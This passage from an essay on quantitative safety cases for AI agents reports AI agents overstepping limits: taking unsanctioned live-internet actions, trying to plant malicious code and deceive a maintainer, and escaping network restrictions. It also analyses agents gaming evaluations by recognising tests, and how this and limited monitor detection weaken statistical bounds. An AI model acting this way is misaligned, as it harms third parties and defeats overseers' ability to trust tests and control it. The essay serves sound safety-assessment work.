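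Even without this problem, someone has to justify the 0.001. Littlewood and Rushby think testing can support a pfd as low as about 0.0001 for channel A, provided that the test demands have the same probabilities as real ones and the oracle is sound. A company could copy its real invoices exactly and still fail the first condition, because an agent may also respond to signs that it is in a test, such as an unusually tidy set of files. Those signs are part of its input, and they occur with different probabilities in real use.

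Suppose the agent recognises a proportion r of tests, behaves perfectly in those, and otherwise fails at the rate q that it would have in real use. Its failure rate in testing is then (1 − r) × q. A clean run of 4,603 tests, which would normally give 99% confidence in a pfd below 0.001, supports only

q < 0.001 / (1 − r).

If the agent recognises half the tests, the limit on its real failure rate is 0.002. If it recognises 99% of them, the limit is 0.1, and if it recognises them all, the tests provide no limit.

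The average rate at which an agent recognises tests can also mislead. Tests of serious misconduct often need an artificial temptation, which may be what makes them recognisable. An agent might recognise only 10% of all tests, but if those include every test on which it would otherwise misbehave, the results will show no misconduct. The relevant rate is the one for demands on which the agent would fail, and nobody can measure it directly without knowing which demands those are.

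Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that would block further training. To support a safety claim, the assessor would also need to know how much the agent's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. If an agent recognised every test but behaved the same way in real use, the recognition would not distort the statistics.

The assessor has to include any remaining doubt in PA. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that the agent recognises every test and would misbehave on one real invoice in ten. No number of clean tests can reduce the 5%, because such an agent would pass them all. This possibility alone adds 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 to PA, five times the figure that the test seemed to support.

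Rare failures are a problem even when the agent never recognises a test. Joshua Clymer, quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, points to problems too rare to appear in evaluations but common enough to occur in deployment.

### Unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on simulated computer networks, where each agent had to solve a cybersecurity challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the 122 runs went beyond the test and took actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two, in a single run, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

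That is nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or 21%, and one of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, or 3%. The other five models had no such runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and deceive its maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but said that it was sometimes only narrowly avoided.

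An assessor therefore can't treat agents of this kind as having a failure-free record. But it would be a mistake to enter 21%, or 8% for all the runs together, as PA for an invoice assistant. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the permitted scope. Few invoices put an agent in that position. (The mistake does not explain everything, since some agents with correct instructions also overstepped.)

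The runs were not independent either. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, and one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used. Ten runs with a shared history are weaker evidence about a failure rate than ten separate failures would be. The assumption that an assistant starts each invoice afresh could fail in the same way. If one copy found a flaw in the check and left a note in the supplier database, every later copy could act on it.

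AISI cannot yet say how far the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario. An agent that believes it is being tested, rightly or wrongly, could behave worse as well as better. If it mistakes real people for characters in an exercise, it may do things to them that it would not do in ordinary use.

How AISI discovered the incident also matters for the oracle. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and specialists reviewed all the runs only after that. AISI is now auditing earlier evaluations for similar behaviour that it may have missed. Until the audit is finished, an earlier run that nobody flagged is weaker evidence than a run that someone checked.

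The runs provide little evidence about the independence step. AISI says that agents often explore their test environment to see what they can reach, but that none tried to break out. Perhaps they would not have done so under any circumstances, or perhaps they saw no weakness worth trying. We can't tell which from runs behind a sound barrier, because an agent that never exploits flaws would behave the same there as one that would exploit the first flaw it found.

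A later incident at OpenAI has the opposite limitation. An agent in training got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The flaw and the violation occurred together, but one case can't show whether the agent would have tried this without the gap.

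An assessor could test the step more directly by running the agent in a closed environment behind two versions of the guard, one sound and one with a planted flaw, and comparing how often the agent attempts something forbidden. Showing with 99% confidence that the agent fails on fewer than one invoice in 1,000 behind the flawed version would again take 4,603 invoices without a failure. The planted flaw would also have to resemble flaws that nobody has found yet, and the agent must not recognise that it was planted.

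Developers already run adversarial tests of containment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of its strongest models that continually try to escape the company's containment or reach the live internet. If they fail, that supports a lower PB. But people told these models to try, so the tests don't show how often an agent would try unprompted.

### Repairs and their costs

The simplest fix is to stop multiplying and rely on PB alone. With a PB of 0.01, there is still a 99% chance that no forbidden payment ever goes through, however the agent behaves. Over a long life, the two-channel formula guarantees hardly more than that, so this guarantee loses little. The limit on the expected number of failures becomes much weaker, because in the remaining 1% of cases a forbidden payment could now go through on every invoice instead of one in 1,000. Restoring the bound of 0.00001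 would require a PB of 0.00001, a tenth of the lowest value that Rushby considers credible. The assessor must also show that the agent can't alter the check or its list of accounts.

A second guard might seem to help. OpenAI says that it uses several layers of protection to reduce its dependence on any one of them. But in the earlier example, 0.006 of a guard's 0.01 probability of imperfection came from doubt about the specification. If two teams build separate guards from that specification, and their other mistakes are independent, the probability that both guards are imperfect is

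0.006 + 0.994 × 0.004² ≈ 0.006.

Doubling the work would remove less than half of the doubt. A second guard could remove more of it if its specification were written by people who had not read the first guard's.

The assessor could also keep the product and put the dependence into C. This adds PB × d to C, the probability that the guard has a flaw that the agent would find and use. If d is 0.1, the addition is 0.001, a hundred times the 0.00001 that Littlewood and Rushby took from nuclear practice. To match their figure, d would have to be 0.001. They chose it for channels with hardly any shared mechanism, so an assessor can't simply reuse it for an agent that receives the guard's refusals and may learn from them.

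Designers can try to lower d by limiting what the agent learns during use. They could remove its memory between invoices, prevent copies from exchanging messages, and stop it after one forbidden proposal. Each measure makes the agent less useful, because even an honest agent needs to know why the check rejected a payment to correct a mistyped account number. The measures also don't change habits the agent acquired in training.

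Freezing the agent's version protects the evidence for PA, because a newer version can behave worse. The Wall Street Journal reported that in OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and more inclined to push ahead without permission, and that OpenAI cancelled its release. An assessor who assumed the newer version was no worse would have been wrong, although the tests did catch the regression. GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than a month. At that pace, a company that ran thousands of realistic tests on each version might finish only when the next one was ready, and a company that stayed with the old version would miss the new version's fixes. Relying on PB alone avoids this problem, since a proof about the permission check does not depend on which agent the check guards.

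Widening use in stages limits the damage while the record is short. But the guarantees for each stage assumed a constant failure rate, and the failure rate of an agent that can discover a flaw in the check isn't constant. Suppose the check is flawed and the agent has a one in 10,000 chance of noticing on each invoice. It has a 9.5% chance of noticing during a first stage of 1,000 invoices, and is almost certain to notice within 100,000. If it misbehaves only after noticing, the first stage will probably be clean, but that will be little evidence that the next one will be.

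Adding more payments of the same kind is also safer than raising the limit on their size, because a record of £100 payments contains no evidence about what the agent does when it can send £10,000. OpenAI's release stages have a similar problem. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before public release. It relies more on containment and monitoring during research, and gives more weight to the model's alignment as access widens. A clean record from research therefore comes mostly from a contained agent, while the later safety claim is about an agent with more freedom.

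### What developers ask of a safety case

Feakins, Habli and Morgan explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that a safety case supports a decision to deploy a system. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for something similar during training. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

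Much of the guidance concerns procedure. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that several senior managers would review each case, and any of them could veto the run. Training would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time. The Indian Express adds that developers should keep tamper-proof records of what agents do, which would help an assessor decide later whether a record was really free of failures. By November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases into its own process. The Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that in December OpenAI's leaders proposed that all developers should demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set capability threshold, but left open who would enforce this.

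These requirements specify documents, reviews and powers to stop. A reactor assessor would also expect a maximum failure probability and a level of confidence in it. Anthropic came closer to this in 2024, when it published sketches of safety cases and said that a safety case should ideally conclude with a bound on the probability of catastrophe. It thought a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety was probably infeasible, and its sketches omitted the detailed quantitative assessments that a full case would need.

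Test scores with error margins would not fill the gap by themselves. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) warns that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports that the company also recommends stating statistical uncertainty. An error margin describes how much the score might vary if the developer repeated the test, but it doesn't cover the possibility that the agent behaves differently outside the test.

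In *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, sets out claims that are closer to the quantities in the bound. The claims concern *subversion*, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its developers' control. Apollo wants developers to be able to claim confidently that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests found no tendency towards it, that the model never attempted it during internal use, and that they would detect the reasoning behind it.

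*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that Apollo will examine these claims inside OpenAI with a team of six for four months. OpenAI has also signed agreements with METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and says the assessments will complement its safety cases.

An assessor could turn two of the four yes-or-no claims into a number. Suppose a model completes 300,000 internal tasks with no detected attempt at subversion, and the monitor would detect 90% of attempts. If the tasks are independent, this gives 95% confidence that the model attempts subversion on fewer than one task in 90,000. If the monitor would detect only half of attempts, the limit is one in 50,000. To use either number as PA for the public version, the assessor would have to show that the model is the same, that customers' tasks resemble the internal ones, and that the model would behave no worse behind a guard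 with a flaw.
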